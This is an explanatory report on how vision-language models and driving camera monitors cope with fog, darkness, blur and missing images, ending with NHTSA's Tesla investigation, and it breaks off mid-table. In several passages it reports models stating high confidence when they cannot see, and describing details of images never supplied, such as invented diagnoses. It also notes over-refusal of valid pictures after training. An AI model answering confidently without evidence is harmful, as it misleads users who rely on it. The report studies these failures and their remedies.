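Ferdous tested two small vision-language models on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers. The models coped well with most kinds of damage, including blur and glare. But when Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, the accuracy of one model, Qwen2-VL, fell from 99% to 22%, about the same as guessing. The confidence it stated in words fell by only 3 percentage points, to 87%. Its confidence as calculated from the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer fell by 6 points. The expected calibration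 error (ECE) was 0.65 for the stated confidence and 0.61 for the calculated confidence.

A low ECE can also be misleading. On clean pictures, Qwen2-VL stated nearly the same confidence every time, which looked well calibrated because nearly every answer was right. Ferdous used the AUC to test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On clean pictures, the AUC was 0.49 for the stated confidence and 0.92 for the calculated confidence. In severe darkness, the AUC for the calculated confidence dropped to 0.62, which isn't clearly better than chance with only 100 pictures.

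A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before softmax. Ferdous fitted the constant on clean pictures and got 0.5. A constant below one makes a model more confident, which suited clean pictures because the model's accuracy on them was higher than its confidence. On dark pictures, the same correction turns a confidence of 87% into about 98%, and the ECE rose from 0.65 to 0.76. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before a picture reaches the model, which a separate input monitor would do.

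### Confidence in thickening fog

In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been through peer review, the degradation has a physical unit. The researchers estimated how far away everything was in 1,000 photographs and added artificial fog. The share of an object's light that gets through is

t = exp(−3.912 × distance / visibility)

Visibility is the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. At 14 metres, a typical distance in these pictures, 42% of an object's light gets through the fog when visibility is 62.5 metres, and 3% when visibility is 15.6 metres.

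The researchers drew a red box around one object in each picture and asked five small vision-language models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to choose its name from four options. In a separate run, the models could also choose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B:

| Visibility | Correct | Calculated confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" |
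|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% |

Guessing among the four options gives 25% accuracy, so the model got no useful information from the picture in the thickest fog. Fauzan and Surya also gave it a plain grey image, and its calculated confidence was 82%, whereas an even split between the options would have been 25%. Evidently this model produces a confidence of around 80% when there is nothing to see.

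Three of the other models behaved similarly, with calculated confidence between 68% and 84% in the thickest fog. The fifth model, SmolVLM2, became less confident as its accuracy fell, dropping from 70% to 38%, so a model's confidence can follow visibility. However, it was also underconfident on clear pictures, where it was right 85% of the time. Asking for a low number when the image was unclear didn't help. With that instruction, Qwen3-VL-2B stated 96% confidence in the thickest fog, higher than without the instruction.

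The yes/no questions are the closest parallel to a missed detection. In the thickest fog, the models answered "No" to nearly every question about whether the object in the box was, say, a car. Three of the models scored between 0% and 1% on questions where the right answer was "Yes", while their average confidence across all the yes/no questions was between 92% and 100%. They treated a lack of evidence for a car as near-certain evidence that no car was there.

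A standard robustness test could easily miss this collapse. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of artificial image corruptions, has five grades of fog. Fauzan and Surya compared them by how much contrast remains in the image and found that they correspond to typical visibilities of 110 down to 55 metres. In that range, the models' accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points of their accuracy on clean images. The visibilities depend on estimated distances that nobody checked against real ones, so the exact visibility at which accuracy collapses is uncertain.

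### Mixed results on driving questions

Results for larger models are less uniform. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of up to about 10 billion parameters on questions about road scenes, using pictures with artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens blockage. On questions from French driving theory tests, none of the corruptions changed accuracy by more than about 2 percentage points. The models got only around half of these questions right on clean pictures, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and general knowledge of driving may have supplied some of the answers.

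Questions about what was in the scene were more sensitive. In glare, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5% and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.495 to 0.634. Such a large ECE suggests that the model was overconfident at every confidence level. If so, its average confidence was about 92% on clean pictures and 93% in glare. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a model built for driving, lost less accuracy (50.0% to 45.1%), and its ECE rose only from 0.191 to 0.219.

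DriveFusionQA, another driving model, became slightly more accurate on the corrupted pictures, and its ECE mostly improved. But an uncertainty score designed to reflect its use of visual evidence became worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across 13 models, mild corruption can raise accuracy while this kind of reliability gets worse. Accuracy alone therefore does not reliably show that the input is fine.

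None of these studies tested the kind of detector that triggers emergency braking, so a carmaker can't use their figures to determine how overconfident its own detector would be.

### Driving models that explain themselves

Some driving models produce a short explanation along with a planned path. If such a model lost sight of the car ahead, the explanation might mention it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who both work at NVIDIA, tested this in *Lost in Fog* (2026) on the company's 10-billion-parameter model Alpamayo R1. The model plans the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points on the road.

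The experiment used 1,996 recorded scenes, each corrupted in eight ways: four levels of noise, darkening, brightening, light fog and dense fog. The planned path was on average 2.00 metres from the recorded one with clean pictures, 2.09 metres in dense fog and 2.30 metres with the heaviest noise. The explanations were less stable. Dense fog changed 34% of them and the heaviest noise changed 53%, counting any change of wording, even a single word.

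Most of the changes were not just stylistic. In one example, the model's explanation was first that it was keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead, but with heavy noise it became that the model was staying in its lane because nothing needed its attention. According to Priyadershi and Frtunikj, the explanations were worded just as confidently when the pictures were corrupted as when they were clean.

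The path differed from the model's own clean-picture path by 4.1 metres on average when the explanation stayed the same, and by 21.8 metres when it changed. By the paper's formula, each figure is the square root of the summed squared differences at all 64 points, not a distance on the road. A steady shift of about 0.6 metres therefore gives 5 metres, and 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical shift of about 2.7 metres. The researchers treat anything over 5 metres as unsafe and call it enough to carry a car across several lanes at motorway speed, but their formula doesn't support that. A different path may also be a better one, for example if the car slows down in fog.

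Still, a changed explanation did tend to come with a changed path, and the researchers evaluated it as an alarm. These approximate counts follow from the rates they report for 1,996 scenes per condition:

| Condition | Paths over the 5-metre limit | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest noise | 375 | 295 | 80 | 66 |
| Dense fog | 944 | 566 | 378 | 107 |
| Heaviest noise | 1,409 | 892 | 517 | 159 |

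Precision, the share of alarms that were right, was at least 0.79 in all eight conditions, but high precision is easier to reach when more paths are over the limit. With the heaviest noise, 71% of the paths were over the limit, so an alarm that went off at random would have had a precision of 0.71. Recall (sensitivity) fell from 0.79 with the lightest noise to 0.63 with the heaviest, and was 0.60 in dense fog. The alarm missed more than a third of the bad cases in the heaviest noise and in dense fog, when a driver would need it most.

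Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that when the visual evidence is weak, the part of the model that writes explanations may fall back on phrases common in its training text. The part that plans the path has no such fallback. This would explain why the model can write a fluent explanation alongside a bad path, but the study didn't test it directly.

The alarm also can't run in a car in its current form. It compares the explanation of a corrupted picture with that of a clean copy, and the researchers acknowledge that a car in fog has no clean copy. They propose comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small model to predict bad paths from the wording of the explanations, but have not tested either. Speed is another obstacle, since the model needed 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre chip.

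### Answers about missing pictures

The extreme case of familiar phrases filling in for weak evidence is a question asked with no image at all. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions in 20 subject areas that referred to an image the researchers hadn't supplied. On average, the models described details of the missing image, without expressing any doubt, more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind that researchers often use in evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Their successors may do better or worse.

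The invented details could be alarming. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it reported disease more often than normal findings, and heart attacks and melanomas were among its common answers. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such an answer would look exactly like one based on a real photograph.

Correct answers can also hide the problem. Across six standard tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the pictures were removed. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions, it scored higher than the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A hospital that judged a model by such a test might not notice if the model stopped receiving images.

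Yet there is evidence that models' internal signals can indicate missing information even when their answers don't. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 models on pairs of artificial videos of physical events. In each pair, a single change to one video made the outcome impossible to determine. The models rarely declined to answer. But the researchers could tell from some models' internal signals whether a question was answerable, with an AUC of up to 0.91, and they could make a model abstain or stop it from abstaining by adjusting those signals. *Mirage Probes* (2026) likewise reports that answering without a picture leaves a recoverable trace inside a model.

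### Teaching a model to decline

So a model can report that it sees badly, and the simplest way to make this possible is to offer it a suitable answer, as Fauzan and Surya did with "too unclear". At a visibility of 7.8 metres, four of their five models chose it for 85% to 97% of the naming questions, and on clear pictures for no more than 4%. The drawback is that in moderate fog, at 62.5 metres, these models still chose it for 8% to 12% of the questions, although they could answer about 95% correctly.

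The remedy is also unreliable. When the option was reworded as "I don't know", Qwen3-VL-2B chose it only 53% of the time at 7.8 metres. SmolVLM2 chose the original wording for 96% of the questions about clear pictures, so that answer is useless as a warning from this model. On the yes/no questions, the other four models hardly ever chose either wording. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), a separate test with questions about hidden objects, no model had both precision and recall above 55% in choosing when to abstain.

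Training works better than wording. Ahmed and colleagues first trained each of ten existing models to match questions with the right pictures, then showed it every training question four times: with the right picture, a blank one, a wrong picture of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong picture of a different kind. The last three pairings were invalid, and the correct response was to decline. Before training, the models answered as if the picture supported the question in 45% to 88% of invalid cases. Afterwards, they did so in 3% to 18%.

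The team trained one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, four times with different random starting points. The averages were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answer, blank picture | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unsupported answer, wrong picture of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Unsupported answer, wrong picture of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Refusal on a valid picture | 2.6% | 14.8% |

An AI judge scored the answers, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it overcounted the unsupported ones. The model refused to answer for between 3.5% and 25% of valid pictures across the four runs, which differed only in their random starting point. Another model, InternVL3-8B, refused for 44% of valid pictures in one run, and its accuracy on valid pictures fell from 53% to 36%.

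The training examples strongly affected what the model learned to decline. When Ahmed and colleagues trained it on only valid and blank pictures, it declined every blank picture but still gave unsupported answers to 92% of the wrong ones. When they instead trained it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid pictures, it gave unsupported answers in 77% of the invalid cases, compared with 45% for the original model. A model trained to decline a black frame might therefore fail to report a badly aimed camera.

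Blur gave a more encouraging result. Although the counterexamples were blank and mismatched pictures, the fully trained model's refusal rate also rose from 29% to 63% as the team blurred valid ones. The remaining 37% may include correct answers, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous answers the model gave.

Whether it is acceptable to refuse good pictures depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 scans are blank. A model with the average rates in the table would catch nearly all 10, but would also refuse about 147 of the 990 good ones. A radiologist could read those scans instead, but a car has nobody to take over for one picture in seven, so its designers would have to combine refusals over time or make the model refuse less often. The refusal rate can be adjusted after training. In one run, the team cut it from 29% to 10% of valid pictures, while unsupported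 answers rose from 6% to 10%.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a separate detector in front of it to reject pictures that didn't fit the question. In their development tests, this setup reduced unsupported answers to 6%, the same as one of the trained versions, and refused slightly fewer valid pictures (26% against 29%). But it answered only 38% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 45% for the trained version.

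## Monitors that judge the quality of the incoming data

Ferdous advises checking a picture before it reaches the model. An input monitor does this by judging whether incoming data are good enough to use. It works separately from the model that detects pedestrians, so it doesn't depend on that model's confidence.

A monitor for the camera behind the hazed windscreen could calculate a few numbers for each frame, such as average brightness and sharpness, or run the frame through a small neural network. It would combine the results into a health score and compare the score with a threshold. Because a passing lorry can briefly fill the view, the monitor would report a fault only if the score stayed low for a set number of frames. The car could then warn the driver, wash the lens, stay further behind the car ahead, rely more on radar or switch a function off.

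### Simple measurements

The numbers can be very simple, but harmless scenes can change each of them too:

| Measurement | Calculation | Sign of trouble | Harmless scene with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | Average difference between neighbouring pixels | Falls with film or fog | A blank wall |
| Contrast | Spread of brightness across the picture | Falls with haze | An overcast day |
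| Saturation | Share of pixels at maximum brightness | Rises with glare | A white lorry in sunshine |
| Lidar point count | Number of returned points per sweep | Falls with dirt on the window | An open field |

Averaging the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels can reveal haze but miss blur. Take a row of four pixels with brightness 50, 50, 150 and 150, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The average difference is 33. Haze that halves the contrast changes the row to 75, 75, 125 and 125, and the average falls to 17. Blur that spreads the edge evenly changes the row to 50, 83, 117 and 150, and the average stays at 33. This measure detects blur only where light and dark alternate closely, as in gravel. Squaring the differences before averaging solves the problem, because the blur then lowers the average from 3,333 to 1,111.

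Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) built a monitor for surveillance cameras that uses brightness and the unsquared version of sharpness, described in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*. It compares each frame with a reference, which is the average of recent frames that passed as clean. In the main test, the monitor averaged 12 such frames and reported a covered lens if sharpness fell below 45% of the reference, average brightness changed by more than 20 but no more than 45 levels, and the new average brightness was between 60 and 120. A second rule detected sudden jumps in brightness.

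The main test used 320 short sequences, half of which had an artificial cover or a suddenly replaced scene. The reported scores imply that the monitor caught 114 of these 160 and raised false alarms on 11 of the other 160. It flagged only 3 of 80 further sequences in which the camera had turned or shifted. On real recordings from two cameras, its sensitivity was 0.667 for covers that fitted its rules and 0.016 for those that didn't.

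It also raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of ordinary video, but that is a short test. A monitor that averages one false alarm every three hours, or eight a day on each camera, would have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time.

Frames that raise an alarm never enter the reference, so a bag over the lens can't change it. But frames taken through a slowly growing film pass as clean, so the reference becomes hazier along with the lens.

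A fixed reference avoids this. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* documentation describes a camera monitor with a learning mode that records each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour. In active mode, the monitor compares live pictures with that record to detect blockage, fogging, lost focus and other faults. Operators have to repeat the learning step when a camera's mounting or scene changes, which suggests the product is meant for stationary cameras. If the lens is already hazy during learning, the haze would presumably become part of the reference.

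According to NVIDIA, the monitor treats every camera as untrusted from startup until the camera has delivered a sustained run of healthy frames. It also reports a camera as untrusted if the monitor's own analysis fails, so a crashed monitor shouldn't be mistaken for a healthy camera. The documentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

### Learned detectors of dirt

A car needs to know where the dirt on its camera is, because mud over the lane matters more than mud over the sky. Simple measurements don't locate the dirt, so researchers at the car parts supplier Valeo trained neural networks to find it. *SoilingNet* (2019) defined the task for car cameras. In *SoildNet*, Das (2019) divided a picture of 1280 by 768 pixels into 240 square tiles and classified each one. Das also shrank the network to under 10% of its original parameters without losing accuracy, so it could run on low-power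 car hardware. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) measured how much of each tile the dirt covered, to trigger a lens-cleaning system.

In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) classified every pixel as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. Their best network classified 94.0% of pixels correctly, compared with a published 87.4% for *TiledSoilingNet*. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Valeo used 76,448 pictures for *TiledSoilingNet* and has released only 5,000 of them.

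Beránek and colleagues also found that the public pictures come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and that Valeo had divided frames from the same run between the training set and the test set. A network could therefore do well in the test by recognising a smudge from the training set. The team made a new split that kept each run together.

The second problem was the labels. The team counted 685 pictures with plainly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous ones and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones. If these groups don't overlap, they make up half of the public set. The team cleaned only the training labels, so the 94.0% partly measures agreement with faulty labels. People disagreed most about the distinction between transparent and semi-transparent, which depends on how recognisable objects are through the dirt. A car would need to make a similar distinction to decide whether it can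 keep driving.

### A health score for cameras

A health score is useful only if it is related to how well the perception model still performs. Performance is usually measured by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. In *VALISENS* (2025), a project that also built a camera monitor, a detector's mAP fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened.

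Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, a preprint under review, tried to predict such losses from a single picture. A small network estimates the severity of twelve kinds of degradation, each from 0 to 1, and a formula combines them into a Global Sensor Health Index:

H = Π (1 − s(i))^e(i)

Here s(i) is the severity of degradation i, e(i) is a weight for how dangerous Aher considers it, and Π means multiplying the twelve results together. At a severity of 0.2, lens blockage alone lowers health to 0.66, and compression alone lowers it to 0.84. A completely blocked lens brings health to zero however good the picture is otherwise, whereas a simple average over the twelve kinds of degradation would hardly change.

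Aher calls a camera healthy at 0.9 or above, degraded from 0.6 to 0.9 and critical below 0.6. The car could respond to a degraded camera by keeping a longer distance or checking its other sensors, and to a critical one by alerting the driver, handing over control or stopping safely. Aher warns that each type of car would need its own limits.

Real driving pictures don't come with labels for camera health, so Aher made training data by artificially degrading pictures from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. The software left some pictures clean and gave the others one or two kinds of degradation at random severities. For fog and defocus, it used estimated distances, so that fog hid distant objects more than near ones. The severities served as labels, and the formula gave the correct health score.

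The network's health estimates were off by 0.064 on average. This figure measures how well the network reproduces the formula. The author chose the formula's weights, so the figure doesn't measure how well the formula reflects danger.

The better test used a separate object detector, YOLOv8n. Aher raised the severity in steps of 0.1 and noted when health fell below 0.8 (a warning) and when the detector's mAP fell to less than 80% of its value on clean pictures (a failure). The lead is the difference in severity between the two:

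| Degradation | Weight | Lead | Correlation of health with mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Rain | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Snow | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Low light | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Motion blur | 1.54 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Compression | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Lens blockage | 1.84 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Defocus blur | 1.54 | No failure | −0.91 |
| Glare | 1.65 | No failure | 0.89 |
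| Dark corners (vignetting) | 0.77 | No failure | 0.75 |
| Sensor noise | 1.05 | No failure | 0.73 |
| Wrong exposure | 0.95 | No failure | 0.90 |

The monitor warned first in all seven cases where the detector failed, by an average of 0.47 on the severity scale. How much warning time this gives depends on the cause. If a film took two years to go from nothing to the worst level, 0.47 would mean about 11 months. If fog thickened over the same range in four seconds, it would mean about two seconds. A splash of mud that blocked the lens at once would leave no time.

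A sensitive alarm will always be early, and by this monitor's formula, each kind of degradation lowers health to 0.8 at a severity between 0.11 and 0.25. The monitor also warned about the five kinds that never made the detector fail. The longest lead, 0.90 for compression, seems partly due to an error. It is possible only if the warning came at a severity of 0.1 or less, where the correct health score is at least 0.92.

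For the seven kinds that caused failures, the paper reports an overall correlation of 0.95 between health and mAP, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The seven separate correlations average 0.83, so the higher figure probably comes from pooling the data. The detector's average confidence had a correlation of 0.90 in the same comparison, but at the chosen threshold it gave no warning before failure.

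### The limits of artificial degradation

Aher also tested the network, without further training, on DAWN, a collection of real pictures of bad weather. The network recognised fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, which is good evidence that it learned more than the quirks of the artificial effects. But DAWN has no measurements of camera health, so the test couldn't show whether a score of 0.7 means the same in real rain as in artificial rain.

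The twelve kinds don't include misaligned lenses, dead pixels, wipers or long-term ageing. According to the paper, real faults also combine in ways the software can't fully imitate, such as a dirty windscreen with road spray, reflections and motion blur. The twelve kinds also leave out the film on the inside of the glass. Fog is probably the most similar, but film, unlike fog, would dim near and distant objects about equally, so the network might not recognise it.

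Aher proposes settling this by measuring visibility, dirt on the lens, lighting and detector performance together on real drives. Until someone does, the result supports only the claim that a small network can recognise known kinds of artificial degradation before they greatly harm one detector's performance.

### An earlier attempt with lidar and radar

Darab and Witcher (2023), in *Sensor Degradation Detection Algorithm for Automated Driving Systems*, had already tried to detect degraded lidar and radar data. The project belonged to Safe-D, a US university transport centre, involved the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, and did not cover cameras. The team took 100 crashes and near-crashes from recordings of ordinary drivers, rebuilt them in simulation and varied them to get 1,155 events. It then added the effects of rain to the simulated sensor data, using models based on test-track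 measurements.

The algorithm converted each signal into a picture of its fluctuations at different frequencies over time. An image classifier, GoogLeNet, then labelled each picture as ordinary noise or degradation. It got 70.37% of the validation cases right. The data seem to have contained equal numbers of both classes, in which case guessing would have scored about 50%. The team split the data into training and validation sets at random. If variants of the same crash ended up in both sets, the 70% may overstate the classifier's accuracy.

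In a conference talk on the project, *ADS Sensor Degradation Testing, Modeling, and Detection*, Huggins (2022) attributed the low accuracy partly to the classifier having only two possible outputs. The rain varied continuously, so the classifier often labeled light rain as no rain. Darab and Witcher recommend estimating the intensity first and then applying a threshold, as Aher's monitor does.

They also wanted a result in under a second, because drivers in most of the recorded crashes began to react less than a second before impact. When the team replayed 44 events step by step, the algorithm performed so poorly that they didn't test the rest. The one-second target seems too strict for many faults, though, because rain that has been falling for ten minutes can be detected long before a pedestrian appears.

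### False alarms at 30 frames per second

Suppose 1% of a camera's frames are degraded, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Only about 15% of its alarms are true, as in the invented fleet of cars, which had the same rates, but the errors come much faster with frames. At 30 frames per second, an hour of driving produces 108,000 frames, of which 1,080 are degraded. The monitor flags 972 of these and also 5,346 healthy frames, or about three false alarms every two seconds. If the Safe-D algorithm's sensitivity and specificity were both 70%, only about 2% of its alarms would be true with 1% of frames degraded.

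Engineers can raise the threshold, but then the monitor misses more degraded frames. The other remedy is to wait for several flagged frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, this would work extremely well:

| Flagged frames required in a row | Share of alarms that are true | Average time to detect lasting degradation | Average time to a false alarm, clean camera |
|---|---|---|---|
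| 1 | 15% | 0.04 s | 0.7 s |
| 2 | 77% | 0.08 s | 14 s |
| 3 | 98% | 0.12 s | 4.7 min |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 0.23 s | 31 h |

The probability that three healthy frames in a row are all flagged is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. Three degraded frames in a row are all flagged 73% of the time, and if a film stays on the glass, the monitor has many more chances to detect it.

But consecutive frames are nearly identical. If a white lorry causes one false flag, it will probably cause another a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose a false flag has a 90% chance of repeating in the next frame, and a correct flag has a 99% chance. The probability of three false flags in a row is then 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4%, which is over 300 times higher than before. Only 18% of alarms are true, hardly better than with a single frame.

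To get back to 98% under these assumptions, the monitor has to wait for about 60 flagged frames in a row. That takes at least two seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres. Even then, false alarms remain if their cause, such as low sun, lasts longer than the wait.

Darab and Witcher faced this trade-off in another part of their project, when they tried to detect random drift in GPS positions. Their method detected 16 of 20 cases whether it observed the signal for three seconds or five, but the shorter window produced more false alarms. Even the three-second window was well over their one-second target.

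A waiting rule can also disable an alarm entirely. The second rule in Ma and colleagues' surveillance monitor detects a sharp change in brightness from one frame to the next. When somebody suddenly covers a lens, the brightness changes once and the picture then stays dark, so a monitor that required two such changes in a row would miss it. The team used no waiting period for this rule in its main test.

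A monitor can wait longer before reporting a slow fault than a sudden one. A monitor for windscreen film could wait for days and compare frames from different journeys, in different light. Ten low scores from ten journeys are much stronger evidence than ten from the same third of a second, because a single lorry or low sun can't have caused them all. Sudden blockage needs a quick response, so its monitor will raise more false alarms unless it uses a second source of evidence, such as another sensor.

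### Bad pictures that do no harm, and good ones that do

Even a monitor that measures picture quality perfectly will sometimes be wrong about safety, because some poor pictures are good enough for the model. In Aher's test, stronger defocus lowered the health score, but the detector's mAP didn't fall steadily and never reached the failure limit. Similarly, two of the three cars in the Virginia Tech tests braked with every radar panel. A monitor that switched off emergency braking whenever it detected a panel would have removed working protection from those cars.

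It is more dangerous when a monitor misses a harmful change. A misaimed camera can still take sharp pictures, and a harmful scanner update that sharpens mammograms might raise their quality score. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that input monitors work for obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones, and that no single monitor covers every risk.

One response is to change what the monitor predicts. Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions rather than unusual data. This would tie the evaluation to one model, so engineers would have to repeat it after every update of the perception software. Aher's score is deliberately independent of the task, and a workshop could use it to find out that a lens needs cleaning even if the current detector still works adequately. A carmaker could use the general score for maintenance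 and the model-specific one for decisions on the road.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

A monitor can reject too much data, as an early field test of medical AI showed. Google's model looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. The system didn't grade photographs below a set quality. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed its use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. They found that the clinics, which had limited resources, often couldn't produce photographs that met the quality threshold.

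According to the technology site TechRecipe, the system couldn't give a diagnosis for more than a fifth of the images. Trying again was difficult because travel and work kept patients from returning.

The threshold was meant to prevent a confident answer from an unreadable photograph, which could falsely reassure someone who was going blind. But rejecting photographs can also leave disease undiagnosed. Suppose the system rejects photographs from 200 patients, 10 of whom have the disease. If half of the 200 never come back, about 5 cases go undetected. If the model had graded the photographs anyway and missed 30% of the cases, it would have missed only 3. Leaving false alarms aside, rejection finds more disease only if the share of patients lost is smaller than the share of cases the model would miss.

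A specialist who reads the rejected photographs can improve those odds. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study in Thailand's national screening programme, an ungradable photograph was enough for a referral, and retina specialists reviewed every image. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred for eye disease, poor vision or ungradable images. With this approach, a patient whose photograph is rejected gets an appointment instead of a request to try again, but there must be enough specialists to see the extra patients.

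## Tesla's degradation detection system and the US defect investigation

Millions of Teslas have an input monitor that is meant to detect when their cameras can't see well enough. NHTSA calls it the degradation detection system and has been investigating since 2024 whether it works. The monitor is part of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, an ADAS that can steer, accelerate and brake for a whole journey under the driver's supervision.

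Teslas used to have radar as well as cameras. In mid-2021 the company began switching to cameras alone. It developed the monitor at that time and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, on why the company turned radar off. He wrote that vision had become so good that radar only made the signal noisier, and that people drive with eyes and a biological neural network. Without radar, a car in thick fog has no second kind of sensor to check the road ahead, so its safety depends on the monitor detecting the fog and the driver taking over in time.

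### From one death to 3.2 million cars

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash* identifies the car as a Model Y and the location as Rimrock, Arizona. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report such crashes to the agency. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, Tesla reported this one on 27 June 2024, seven months later. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the monitor. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the crash prompted the update.

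NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and puts the number of cars with FSD at about 2.4 million. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency asked how many visibility alerts each car had produced and how long before the crash the last one came. The agency also suspected that the drivers might not have known they had to judge whether conditions were suitable for FSD.

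On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer model years. It issued two summaries that day, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), one to close the first stage and one to open the second. The suspected problem had also narrowed. In 2024 it was that FSD failed to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, and by 2026 it was that the monitor failed to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

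### The finding

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. The summaries don't specify which failure occurred in each crash or how many seconds before the crash any alert came. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings in which the system missed the degradation or alerted the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

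That describes particular crashes. The claim that the monitor has a safety defect is still an allegation. NHTSA says the incident data raise this concern about both the monitor Tesla first released and the later updated version.

NHTSA counts nine incidents, including one death and one injury. It learned of seven from crash reports or the media and two from Tesla. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no consumer complaints. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the detection system works, because a driver whose car gave no warning may never learn that its cameras' view was degraded.

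Tesla also analysed the nine incidents and told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed at the time. By Tesla's estimate, then, the update would have prevented at most three of the crashes, since an earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The nine crashes may not be all the relevant ones. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in parts of the period. For example, a search for glare crashes would miss a recording that nobody had labelled "glare". NHTSA also has a separate inquiry into late reports. Its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) refers to numerous crashes that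 Tesla reported several months or more after they happened.

Investigators have also looked at a longer list of incidents. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) concerns data that NHTSA requested in December 2025 on 22 reported incidents, and a March 2026 letter with the same title concerns eight more. The engineering analysis will also examine six recent incidents that may be related.

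### A correct alert that comes too late

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, towards a broken-down vehicle in a cloud of dust. FSD doesn't detect the vehicle and keeps its speed. Once an alert appears, the driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the problem and brake, and the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. To avoid a collision, the alert has to come at least this long before the car would reach the vehicle:

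T = t + v / (2a) = 2.5 + 27.8 / (2 × 7) ≈ 4.5 seconds

Here t is the driver's reaction time, v is the speed and a is the deceleration.

| Time left when the alert appears | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 167 m | Stops 42 m short |
| 4.5 s | 125 m | Stops just short |
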